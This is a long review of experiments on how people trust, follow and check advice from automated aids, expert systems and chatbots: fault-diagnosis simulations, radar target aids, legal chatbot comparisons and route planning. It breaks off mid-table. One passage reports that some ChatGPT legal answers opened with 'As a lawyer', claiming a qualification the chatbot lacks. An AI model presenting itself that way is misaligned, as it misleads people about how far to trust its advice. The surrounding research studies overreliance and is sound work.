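The six-percentage-point difference in reported targets amounts to about nine of the 144 trials on which the aid gave advice. The aid's confidence rating for each image had a much larger effect than its general reputation. People reported a target on 36% of trials when the aid was 25% confident and on 75% when it was 75% confident.

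The expert's lead in trust shrank from 1.18 points before the task to 0.47 at the end of a session, but it did not reverse as it had in the luggage study. Spain had expected trust in the expert to fall faster during the experiment, particularly when the aid's confidence was low, but he did not find this pattern. The wording of the advice may explain why the two studies' results differed. An aid that gives a definite answer about a bag is plainly wrong when the bag turns out to be empty, but one that reports 25% confidence that a target could be present has hardly made a mistake when there isn't one, so users had less reason to lose trust in the expert.

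This experiment can't show whether praise raised people's reliance on one aid or criticism lowered their reliance on the other, because the comparison group had no aid and nobody used the same aid with a neutral description. Both descriptions included supposed test results that participants had no reason to doubt, so a single word on a screen would probably have a smaller effect.

### Whether more false alarms meant worse decisions

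People with the "expert" aid reported more targets that were not there, but they also reported more targets overall, and some of the additional ones were real.

When the image was poor, participants could barely tell targets from other objects by eye. Suppose, for simplicity, that the image told them nothing. If the aid is 75% confident and they report a target on a share *q* of trials, the proportion they get right is

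0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.25 + 0.5*q*

Spain took 75% as the right rate of compliance in this case because it matched the aid's confidence. The expert's users reported a target on 82% of these trials, so by that standard they complied too much. But they would have scored highest by reporting a target every time. According to the equation, that would make them right 75% of the time, compared with 66% at a compliance rate of 82% and 62.5% at a rate of 75%.

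At 50% confidence the extra compliance would make no difference on average, because people who can't see anything useful in the image will be right half the time whatever they answer. At 25% confidence it would reduce accuracy. The description of the aid had no significant effect on overall detection scores, so the gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out.

This calculation assumes that missing a target is as bad as reporting one that isn't there, which was true under the experiment's scoring. A soldier who might fire on a friendly vehicle should be much more worried about false alarms.

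### Following the expert without checking less

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss report results from the same task with 41 participants. The label affected compliance only when the image was poor and the aid was 50% or 75% confident. Out of 24 trials at 75% confidence, participants with the expert aid reported a target on an average of 20.3, compared with 17.8 for those with the novice aid. At 50% confidence, the averages were 15.7 and 12.8. The two reports may share participants, so together they provide weaker evidence than two independent experiments would.

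Spain and Bliss compare the extra false alarms to automation bias. They may be right, but people could have produced the same results while examining every image equally carefully.

Suppose that targets are present half the time, and that a viewer has seen a poor image that makes a target half as likely to be present as absent. The viewer believes that a positive message from an expert aid is three times as likely when a target is present as when it is absent, and that one from a novice is only one and a half times as likely. The viewer multiplies the odds of a target based on the image, 1/2, by 3 if the message comes from the expert or by 1.5 if it comes from the novice, and reports a target if the result is greater than 1.

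| What the viewer saw | Odds of a target after the expert's message | Odds of a target after the novice's message |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image, 2 to 1 against a target | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so "yes" | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so "no" |
| Clear image, 4 to 1 against a target | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so "no" | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.38, so "no" |

The label changes the viewer's answer for the poor image but not for the clear one, which is the pattern Spain and Bliss found. The viewer looked just as hard in all four cases, and only the weight they gave the message changed. A rise in agreement therefore can't by itself show that people are checking less.

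Spain measured both response criterion and sensitivity, which could help separate these explanations. Users of the adviser presented as an expert had a lower criterion (−0.17 compared with −0.03), which fits the example in the table. If they had also looked less carefully, their sensitivity should have been lower.

The results for the clear images show a slight sign that participants searched less hard with the expert aid. When the aid was 25% confident, average sensitivity was 0.63 with the expert and 0.95 with the novice. At 50% confidence it was 0.49 and 0.79, and at 75% it was almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.48. Participants knew which aid they had before they saw any images, so those with the expert could have made less effort during the one second available. But this is weak evidence, because sensitivity varied a great deal from person to person and overall scores did not differ significantly.

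The image disappeared before participants read the advice, so they could not check it again. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of an operator who has just glanced at the gauges and must decide whether to believe the adviser, but not that of an operator who can still check the gauges after reading the advice. Dijkstra's law experiment comes closer to the second situation, because participants could read the attorney's notes, but it used only one label.

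### When a human adviser disagrees

An operator may have a colleague whose opinion conflicts with the automated adviser's. In *Who's the real expert here?*, Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019) studied this kind of conflict. Participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, with help from a person and an automated aid. The researchers varied how expert each adviser seemed by changing its description.

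People generally trusted the human adviser more, even when the automated aid seemed similar to an expert. They favoured the automated aid only when it was described as having far more expertise than the person. Their trust strongly predicted whose advice they relied on.

In Madhavan's luggage study, by contrast, people always gave machines higher trust ratings. The design of the tasks may partly explain the difference. Participants in the convoy study saw a person and a machine at the same time, which encourages direct comparison. Searching an image for contraband may also seem more like a job for a machine than judging where insurgents will attack.

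Disagreement between advisers could lead operators to check more or to check less. If the valve adviser blames valve 3 and a technician blames the filter, the operator has a reason to read the gauges, since one of the two advisers must be wrong. But the operator could also just follow whichever is the greater expert, in which case a strong expert label would remove the best reason to check. Pearson and colleagues recorded trust and reliance, so their results show which adviser people followed but not whether they looked for more evidence first.

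### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to trust advice less when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Work by Dietvorst and colleagues is a standard reference for it. The opposite tendency, to rely more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues found it for numerical estimates, forecasts and even judgments of romantic attraction.

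Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, summarise an attempt by Hou and Jung to reconcile the two sets of studies. Hou and Jung noticed that the studies describe their machines differently. People accept a machine's advice when researchers present the machine as powerful and competent, and reject it when researchers present the machine as less competent than a human. On this account, participants in both sets of studies could have had the same attitude to machines, and the apparent conflict would come from the descriptions.

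The convoy study fits this explanation well, since a large enough advantage in described expertise overcame people's preference for the human. So does the high opinion people had of "expert systems" in 1998. The luggage studies are harder to explain this way. Madhavan's novice advisers were described as equally expert whether they were people or machines, but participants still depended more on the machines. The human and machine experts were also described as equals, but the machines lost more support after errors. Hou and Jung could reply that people bring their own assumptions about machines to any description. That is plausible, but a researcher would then have to measure those assumptions as well as vary the description.

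What studies compare may also contribute to the conflict. In *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, Bogert points out that most earlier research compared an algorithm's recommendation with the participant's own belief. People tend to be overconfident, so someone who ignores an algorithm may be just as ready to ignore another person. To avoid this, Bogert showed people identical advice and said it came from either an algorithm or a crowd.

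Hou and Jung's explanation also treats acceptance of a machine as a single response, but Aydin and Malle found that people can trust one adviser less than another and still be persuaded as much by it. In their first study, 196 people read about a request for parole and a plea of insanity. They rated their support for one of the decisions on a 100-point scale, read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. The arguments shifted support by 5 to 9 points on average, with no clear difference between the two advisers. But people approved of the AI adviser less, giving it an average rating of 49.1 in the insanity case, compared with 59.0 for the human. The gap in the parole case was similar but could have been due to chance.

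In the second study, 211 people each heard from both advisers, who argued for opposite decisions. Again, the two were about equally persuasive and people approved of the human more. They rated the AI adviser slightly lower for competence and reliability (3.14 compared with 3.47), but much lower for moral qualities such as sincerity (2.54 compared with 3.48).

In the first study, people's approval of an adviser was also unrelated to how far its argument persuaded them. In the convoy study, by contrast, trust strongly predicted reliance. A legal argument can persuade people on its merits, but when a recommendation comes without reasons, they have little to go on except its source. An adviser's label might therefore matter more when the advice comes without reasons, though neither study varied whether reasons were given.

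An operator who dislikes or distrusts an adviser can still be persuaded by it. For example, they might rate the valve adviser poorly in a staff survey and still drain the line because its explanation sounded right.

### Chatbots that sound like lawyers

Chatbots give legal advice in fluent prose, with reasons, but have no legal qualifications. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from ChatGPT and specialist lawyers to the same 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by ChatGPT. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer.

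| | ChatGPT's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers did not know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Readers knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Readers who did not know the source preferred the chatbot's advice, and a second experiment with 78 people found the same preference (7.08 compared with 6.82). Among readers who knew the source, the difference was not significant. The word "lawyer" may have worked as an expert label and made up for less appealing text. However, the statistical evidence that knowing the source changed the preference was weak, and readers who knew the source rated both kinds of answer somewhat higher.

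The experiment also contained an accidental expert persona, because three of ChatGPT's 18 answers began with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Schneiders and colleagues left these openings in for the first two experiments and removed them for the third, in which 110 people had to guess who had written each answer. Readers in the first two experiments would have seen one or two of the openings on average, probably too few to explain the preference for the chatbot. It would be easy to test the persona's effect by adding "As a lawyer" to a random half of the answers and recording whether readers looked up the laws cited.

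In the third experiment, people told the two sources apart better than chance. By contrast, participants in the Wharton School study in ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) said they preferred ethical advice from a human but struggled to tell which advice was human, and their aversion to AI advice decreased as they saw more of it. If readers can't recognise a source, their general views about it can't protect them from its mistakes. Even if they do recognise it, they still don't know whether a particular answer is wrong.

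An appealing answer may still need checking, as one of the legal questions shows. A man said his father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot accepted this name and explained that section 5(1)(a) of the law makes it an offence to obstruct the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the traffic orders in force on particular roads. The lawyer also questioned the account because the man said his father "rode" over a speed bump but seemed to be describing a car. The chatbot's answer reads more smoothly partly because it doesn't raise these doubts.

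These experiments do not show that people prefer the chatbot because it is fluent or sounds sure of itself. The answers also differed in content, vocabulary and level of detail, and the researchers did not vary any of these separately. To isolate the effect of confidence, they would need to present the same legal claim once hesitantly and once confidently.

Research on other aids suggests that stated confidence could have a large effect and can be useful. Spain describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots flew simulated flights in icy conditions with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence ratings for its own diagnosis stalled less often, estimated its accuracy better and were less likely to follow it too often than pilots who knew only that it was 70% accurate overall. But those ratings gave the pilots information about when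 the aid was likely to be right. A chatbot's assured sentence comes with no such information, so a reader who responds to it as the pilots did to the ratings may be responding to style.

The ratings also don't show how much readers would have checked before acting. Readers could not look anything up during the experiment, and the advice sometimes included checking with someone else. Both the chatbot and the lawyer told the man with the traffic question to consult a solicitor, so a reader who felt confident about acting on that advice might have been planning to consult one.

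## Experiments that record whether people check

To learn whether people check advice, an experimenter has to record what they do between receiving it and acting on it. One way is to hide the evidence until they ask for it. If the gauges on either side of valve 3 stay blank until the operator clicks on them, a computer can record whether the operator looked before ordering a new valve. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used this method in several experiments. They added a fault-diagnosis aid to a simulated process plant, so participants took advice and supervised automatic equipment at the same time.

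### Ways of recording a check

A count of clicks means little unless the experimenter knows how many the check required. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. They then gave each participant a score:

*V* = (necessary readings opened before the repair order) / (all necessary readings)

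The score is the share of essential readings that an operator opens. An operator who needs the pressure on both sides of a valve and looks at only one scores 0.5, and opening irrelevant gauges does not raise the score. A looser version also counts readings that are useful but not essential. The two versions are not comparable, because someone who opened 60% of the useful readings may have opened all the essential ones.

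A low score shows that a check was incomplete, which is not always a mistake. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) models how people search for information when its reliability varies, and concludes that adapting their strategy to the situation makes sense. The score *V*, however, is based on a full check for every diagnosis, no matter how reliable the aid or how minor the fault.

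Other measures suit other tasks, and each can miss something.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened | Whether the person called up the evidence | Whether they took it in |
| Gaze | Where the person looked, when the evidence is always visible | Whether they took it in |
| Time before accepting | How long the person waited | What they were doing meanwhile |
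| Clicks on cited sources | Whether the person opened a source | Whether they read it, and any search they made elsewhere |
| Questions straight afterwards | What the person remembers of the evidence | Evidence they understood and then forgot |

People can look at a display without noticing what is on it, so even gaze, which may seem the most direct of these measures, is not proof of checking. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight system's mode and still made an error about the mode. Time is the hardest measure to interpret by itself, because an operator who waits thirty seconds before ordering a repair may be checking carefully or dealing with another alarm.

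### A life-support system with a fault-finding aid

The Berlin group uses AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system in which Reichenbach and colleagues tested learned carelessness. The system normally runs by itself and has subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. In the 2012 version, nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, including blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

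A fault sets off a red master alarm and starts a clock. The operator has to identify the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm stays red if it was the wrong one. The operator controls the affected subsystem by hand until the right repair is finished. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These two tasks draw attention away from checking, much as the tracking and fuel tasks drew attention away from the gauges in the flight simulations.

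The aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays a diagnosis when the alarm goes off, and the operator can click on the plant's instruments to check it. The operator can recognise most faults by their pattern of symptoms, which takes two to four readings. In one case, AFIRA named a fault that would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level, but the flow was much lower. An operator who opened the flow meter and took in the number had good reason to reject the diagnosis. For the hardest faults, the operator also has to make two changes to the system and watch the response, because two faults look the same until then.

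AFIRA's users have several advantages over most people who take advice. They have learned to find the faults without help, they can see the evidence with one click, and the alarm light soon shows whether the repair worked. If they still accept wrong advice, a lack of skill or evidence can't be the whole reason.

### Advice from an aid that had always been right

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand and then divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second received AFIRA's diagnoses, and the third also received a list of what to do. AFIRA carried out the whole repair for the fourth group once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters warned the three aided groups that AFIRA was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. AFIRA then gave 18 correct diagnoses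 over about two hours, followed by a wrong one.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only 1 of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong, so the advice must have caused most of the errors, not the difficulty of the fault. The students had not lost their skill either. When the experimenters removed the aid for the last part of the session, the aided groups diagnosed faults as accurately as at the start, and faster.

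The aid was still useful. Students who used it diagnosed almost all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. Over all 19 faults, including the one that AFIRA got wrong, students were correct about 98% of the time with the aid and 91% without it. These averages count every fault equally, so the aid would look less useful if the nineteenth fault had been the one that could kill the crew.

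During the 18 correct diagnoses, these students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share stayed stable. They opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, since the students had learned which readings they needed. The pattern fits the theory that people save effort by cutting the least valuable checks first. Learned carelessness would also have predicted fewer checks of the necessary readings, which did not happen.

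Students completed a slightly smaller share of the necessary steps when checks were harder, as they would if they were saving effort. They completed 97.6% when a diagnosis needed two readings, 93.1% when it needed three or four, and 91.1% when it also required changes to the system. The decline for the hardest faults was mainly in the group for which AFIRA carried out repairs. Most of these students opened the right readings but tended to leave out the changes. They never had to operate the controls after confirming a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that this made them less likely to operate the controls while checking.

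The three versions of AFIRA help in comparing advisers with controllers because they gave the same diagnoses and differed only in how much work they took over afterwards. Students with the most automated version took 20.9 seconds on average to order a repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two groups. Leaving the action to the user may therefore encourage a little more checking, perhaps because the user has to think about the plant anyway. But it didn't clearly prevent errors. The wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students who received only diagnoses, seven of those who also received a list of actions, and five of those with the most automated aid. With groups this small, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

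Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier experiment with almost the same task. Their most automated aid carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it, and its users spent more time checking than users of an aid that only gave advice. But this aid always waited for a fixed interval before acting, so accepting its diagnosis early saved no time. In the 2012 experiment, confirming a diagnosis sooner started the repair sooner. Both results make sense if people check more when checking doesn't delay them. However, the experiments also differed in other ways, and Manzey and colleagues warn that practice effects make the earlier one hard to interpret.

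### Not looking, and looking without taking it in

Surprisingly, click logs from the 2012 experiment showed that 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong. The other seven had skipped a necessary reading.

Two different failures therefore lead to the same mistake, and a simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Let *k* be the share of users who check fully, *m* the share of those who follow the wrong advice anyway, and *g* the share of all other users who follow it. The overall share who follow it is

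(1 − *k*) × *g* + *k* × *m*

Suppose that 60% check fully, that 15% of these misread the evidence, and that everyone else accepts the advice. Then

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.49

so 49% follow the wrong advice. Of these 49 percentage points, 40 come from people who did not look properly and 9 from people who looked but didn't take in the contradiction. A rule that made everyone open the gauges would reduce the total to 15%, if people read them no better than before. Clearer gauges that nobody misread would reduce it only to 40%. In practice *g* is probably below 1, because even a partial check may turn up a suspicious reading.

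In the Berlin experiment, failures to take in the evidence were a larger part of the problem. Of the aided students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Another 24 aided students rejected it, so at most 35 can have checked fully. This means at least 31% of the students who checked fully were still misled, about twice the rate in the example. Many of the errors would have remained even if all the aided students had opened every necessary reading.

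Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time per reading before the wrong diagnosis, so those times could not have predicted who would accept it.

Manzey and colleagues examined this in a second experiment, with 88 students, which Reichenbach and colleagues had reported in 2010. Five students followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis after a full check, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway, but could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked, so a generally poor memory for numbers is unlikely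 to explain the errors.

Of the 11 misled participants, only that fifth student clearly saw the contradiction and dismissed it. Most of the 11 seem to have made their error before weighing any evidence. Psychologists might have expected many more cases like the fifth student's, because an operator who trusts an expert could reasonably decide that a gauge is faulty.

Questions asked afterwards cannot show exactly what happened when the other four looked at the screen. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right. They may have paid no attention to the number, misread it as the one they expected, or forgotten it and later worked out what it must have been. Manzey and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. The times fit that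 view but do not prove it, since a student who misread a low flow as normal would have had no reason to look at it longer.

The instructions may have contributed to this result. The experimenters told students to check every diagnosis, and a student can obey by clicking on the right gauges without much thought. Similarly, a plant that disciplines operators for skipping checks might have logs that show thorough checking even though operators do little of it.

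The second experiment also suggests that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring checking. Students whose aid failed at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses from it to regain their trust. Their checking did not fall as their trust returned, and they kept opening almost all of the necessary readings until the end. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the early failure was having less effect on how much they checked.

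### Missed events and wrong prompts

An aid can also mislead people by failing to report something. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on both kinds of error. They divided 80 students into two groups to fly a basic flight simulator, one with an automated aid and the other with instruments alone. They told the students that the gauges were fully reliable, but students with the aid missed many more events than the other group when the aid failed to prompt them, and also followed wrong prompts that the gauges contradicted.

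The students knew that the gauges were reliable, so they had little reason to believe the aid when the two disagreed. They are therefore less likely to have weighed both and sensibly preferred the aid. But their responses do not show whether they looked at the gauges. As Manzey and colleagues note, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick allowed that people may follow wrong advice either because they do not seek other evidence or because they discount it.

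Researchers need a record of checks to tell these apart. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey collected one for both kinds of error in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They gave 24 students an earlier version of AutoCAMS, and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. They warned all the students that AFIRA could fail, and during training half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults. In the main session, AFIRA handled most of the 14 faults correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

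| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that AFIRA missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone helped very little at the first missed fault. By the second, the students who had received only a warning had experienced a miss themselves and did almost as well as the others. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This experiment supports that conclusion for instructions but suggests that people can learn from training if the aid fails during it. With only 23 students, though, one or two people could change these percentages a lot.

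The missed alarms did not affect how students treated AFIRA's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Habitual checking therefore predicted who would catch the error, unlike in the later experiment. In this experiment, only about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, so most of the errors came from incomplete checking.

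A related experiment gave students wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms, and had the reverse effect. According to Bahner and colleagues, these students later checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but did not open more readings than them when no alarm was on. Manzey and colleagues report that in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 study of this kind of training, only 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Students who had never seen AFIRA fail were more likely to leave their checks incomplete.

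These two experiments suggest that people learn which of an aid's functions to distrust. An operator whose valve adviser failed to report a leaking seal may start inspecting the seals more often, but still drain the line the next time the adviser names valve 3. Muir and Moray's pump operators let distrust of one function spread to the other, but AFIRA's users did not. The results fit Meyer's distinction between responding to a warning and assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no warning. They also count against any theory in which one overall impression of the system, such as "this is an expert", determines all checking. A label might still determine how much people check at first, before they have seen any failures.

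The proportion of participants misled by a wrong diagnosis in these simulations ranged from 12.5% in the experiment with 88 students to 74% in this one. Because the results varied this much across similar tasks, no single figure can represent how often people follow wrong advice. The experiments differed in training, practice with failures and the particular wrong diagnosis, and each of these could make a large difference.

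### Interventions as tests of the cause

Experimenters can test why people fail to check by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether errors become less common. McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment showed pilots the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis, which made them less likely to rely on the aid too much. If the pilots had been relying on a fixed habit or the aid's general reputation, the display should have had little effect. The result favours theories in which people respond to the chance that a particular piece of advice is wrong. It does not show that the pilots looked for more evidence when confidence was low, because they could have avoided errors by giving the aid's message less weight.

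Another method is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants and a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong suggestions. In one design, participants had to make their own decision before the suggestion appeared; in others, they had to ask for it or wait for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and its explanation at once, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

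This favours the theory of shallow processing. The participants evidently could catch more errors than they usually did, and delaying the advice led them to use that ability. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who do not, as Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts. But saving effort could also explain much of the result, because someone who has already worked out an answer needs little extra effort to compare it with the machine's. The experiment recorded whether participants accepted wrong suggestions, but not whether they searched for evidence, so it did not test either explanation against data on checking.

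Experimenters can more easily control how much effort a check takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI system's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Larger payments for correct answers also made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones.

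Both the stakes and the effort of checking mattered, as expected if people skip checks to save effort. These results are hard to explain if people defer because they think the task is beyond them, or follow an adviser purely because of its category. In these experiments, the explanation told people which route to trace, but they got independent evidence only by tracing it in the maze. Similarly, an explanation that cites a gauge leads to a check only if the operator then reads the gauge.

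### When explanations distract

Explanations did not have the same benefit in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), in which 529 online participants played a game called the Diner's Dilemma. A player repeatedly eats out with two simulated companions, and the three split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. Lobster always earns the player more points from a single meal: 24 rather than 20 if both companions order hot dogs, and 13.33 rather than 8.57 if both order lobster. But hot dogs can be the better choice in the long run if the companions tend to copy the player's last order. If they always copied it, a player would earn 20 points a meal by sticking to hot dogs and 13.33 by sticking to lobster.

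To choose well, the player had to work out how the companions responded. A panel on the screen showed the earlier orders. When the player moved the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended a dish, and for some players it also displayed a bar chart of the expected points from each dish. The log of mouse movements recorded when players asked for advice, but not whether they consulted the panel. However, Schaffer and colleagues interrupted the second game to ask players how often each companion had responded in kind. A player who had been following the independent evidence in the panel should have been able to answer.

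Explanations did not generally change how often people followed the advice. They had a clear effect only on the quarter of players who reported the least familiarity with such games. These players followed the advice about 40% of the time with explanations and 30% without. That need not mean they became less careful. The best version of the Dining Guru chose the better dish 78% of the time and the worst version 60%, compared with 59% for players, so following the advice more often would have improved most players' results, and the least familiar had good reason to defer.

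When they saw explanations, the players who reported the most familiarity did not follow the advice more, but they knew less about how their companions were behaving. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias, but the term does not fit well, because the explanations did not make these players rely more on the advice. A better explanation may be that the chart drew some of their attention from the game. This is harmful if the adviser later makes a mistake, because the player will have less evidence for catching it. But the experiment measured awareness at one moment, and the result does not show that explanations led these players to make worse choices.

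People who called themselves familiar with such games did worse on a test of the rules than other players and made slightly fewer good choices. They reported more trust in the Dining Guru than other players did, but followed its advice less. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the advice was good but their own judgment better, or may just have been polite in the survey. In either case, their trust ratings would have given a misleading picture of how they used the advice.

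These findings do not fit the theory of dependence well. It predicts that people who know little will defer, but some of those who knew least followed the advice least, because they did not realise how little they knew. If dependence affects behaviour, it must work through people's beliefs about their own ability. The loss of awareness when people were given explanations fits better with theories based on limited attention, including the theory that people try to save effort, but none of the theories predicts that only people who feel familiar with a task will be distracted.

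A different version of the Dining Guru came closer to a forced first judgment, because players had to use two sliders to estimate how often their companions responded in kind before it gave any advice. These players knew more about their companions than players whose adviser made the estimates automatically. They also followed the advice less when it contained errors, while errors had almost no effect on how much players with the fully automatic version followed it. According to Schaffer and colleagues, only players who used the sliders or saw an explanation could notice the errors. This supports the idea that people check more effectively when a check has a real chance of revealing a mistake.

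### Expertise and checking in one experiment

None of these experiments both varies how expert the adviser seems and records whether people check its advice. Spain varied the description of an aid, but his participants could not look at the radar image again after seeing the advice. The Berlin experiments recorded every reading people opened, but all their participants received the same description of AFIRA. Any argument that perceived expertise reduces checking therefore has to combine results from different experiments, and it remains possible that the description changes only how much weight people give to the advice.

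AutoCAMS could be adapted to test the claim directly. Half of the participants would read that specialists had built AFIRA and that it had passed demanding tests, and the other half would read a more modest description. Both groups would receive the same diagnoses. The experimenters should leave out the instruction to check every time, because a label's effect would be hard to detect among students who open more than 90% of the necessary readings. They should also ask participants about the readings right after the wrong diagnosis, in case the label changes how carefully people look without changing how often.

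Such an experiment would need many more people than the Berlin group used. Suppose 60% of users check a diagnosis fully under the modest description and 45% do under the expert one. An experimenter who observed one decision per person would need about 173 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level. The groups in the AutoCAMS experiments had about 12 to 22 people. Observing each person over many diagnoses would reduce the number required, but only for ordinary checks, since people who have caught one wrong diagnosis tend to check the next more carefully.

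A chatbot would make it easier to recruit that many people, because they could take part online without learning to run a life-support system. Participants could ask for advice, receive prepared answers with links to sources, and decide whether to act on them. Some answers would contain a claim that the linked source contradicts. The experimenter would log which links participants opened before deciding. Searches in other windows would also have to be recorded, because looking up a claim independently is a better check than following the chatbot's own link. Asking participants about the contradictory passage would help identify those who opened the page without taking it in.

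## Professionals using advisory systems

Most participants in the experiments on checking were students or online workers who had just learned their task. Professionals should be better at catching bad advice. A technician who has repaired valves for twenty years knows which gauge to read and when a diagnosis looks odd for that kind of fault. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, skill raises *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, and lowers *c*, the time and effort it takes. But a technician who has used the adviser for years without trouble and has three other jobs waiting may still not check.

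Woods asked in 1985 what level of expertise people need to recognise a machine's wrong output, and whether they could keep that expertise once the machine did most of the work. He quotes a complaint about programs that design integrated circuits. When such a program leaves five wires unconnected, an experienced engineer has to finish the job. Even with a good knowledge of circuits, the engineer doesn't know why the program put the other parts where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

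### Technicians who followed and technicians who steered

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians use an expert system to look for faults in electromechanical equipment. The program worked much like Woods's "machine expert", requesting tests and observations that the technician then supplied. Technicians had to do much more than collect data, which was almost all the designers had expected of them. Some faults were outside the program's competence. Some of its instructions were so vague that technicians had to work out what they meant, and a mistake in carrying out a test could misdirect its search for the fault.

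Passive users carried out each instruction even when the program had gone off track. They spent more time on unproductive paths and reached more dead ends. Active users kept their own idea of what might be wrong, noticed when the program's requests no longer made sense, and steered it back towards the fault.

The valve adviser could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an operator types a pressure of 20 instead of 2.0, and the adviser begins a series of questions about the filter. A passive operator answers them all and gets a diagnosis of a dirty filter, while an active operator wonders why the questions are no longer about valve 3 and finds the typing mistake.

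This kind of checking happens during the consultation, before the system gives a final answer to accept or reject. It resembles supervisory control, because the technician watches a process and decides when to intervene. But the technicians chose their own roles, so the active ones may have done better because they were more skilled rather than because they were active. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to assign technicians of equal skill to the two roles.

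### Airline pilots and a suggested route

Many advisory systems present a finished plan, with no line of questioning for the user to follow. Woods wondered whether a machine that offered its own solution would broaden or narrow people's search for alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

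Each pilot used a computer to change the route of a flight that was heading into bad weather. With the first version of the program, pilots sketched their own routes on a map and the computer worked out the time and fuel. The second version could also find a route on request, once the pilot had set limits on turbulence and rain. The third did everything the second could and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Ten pilots used each version, and all worked through the same four cases in the same order.

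| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored more than one specific route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
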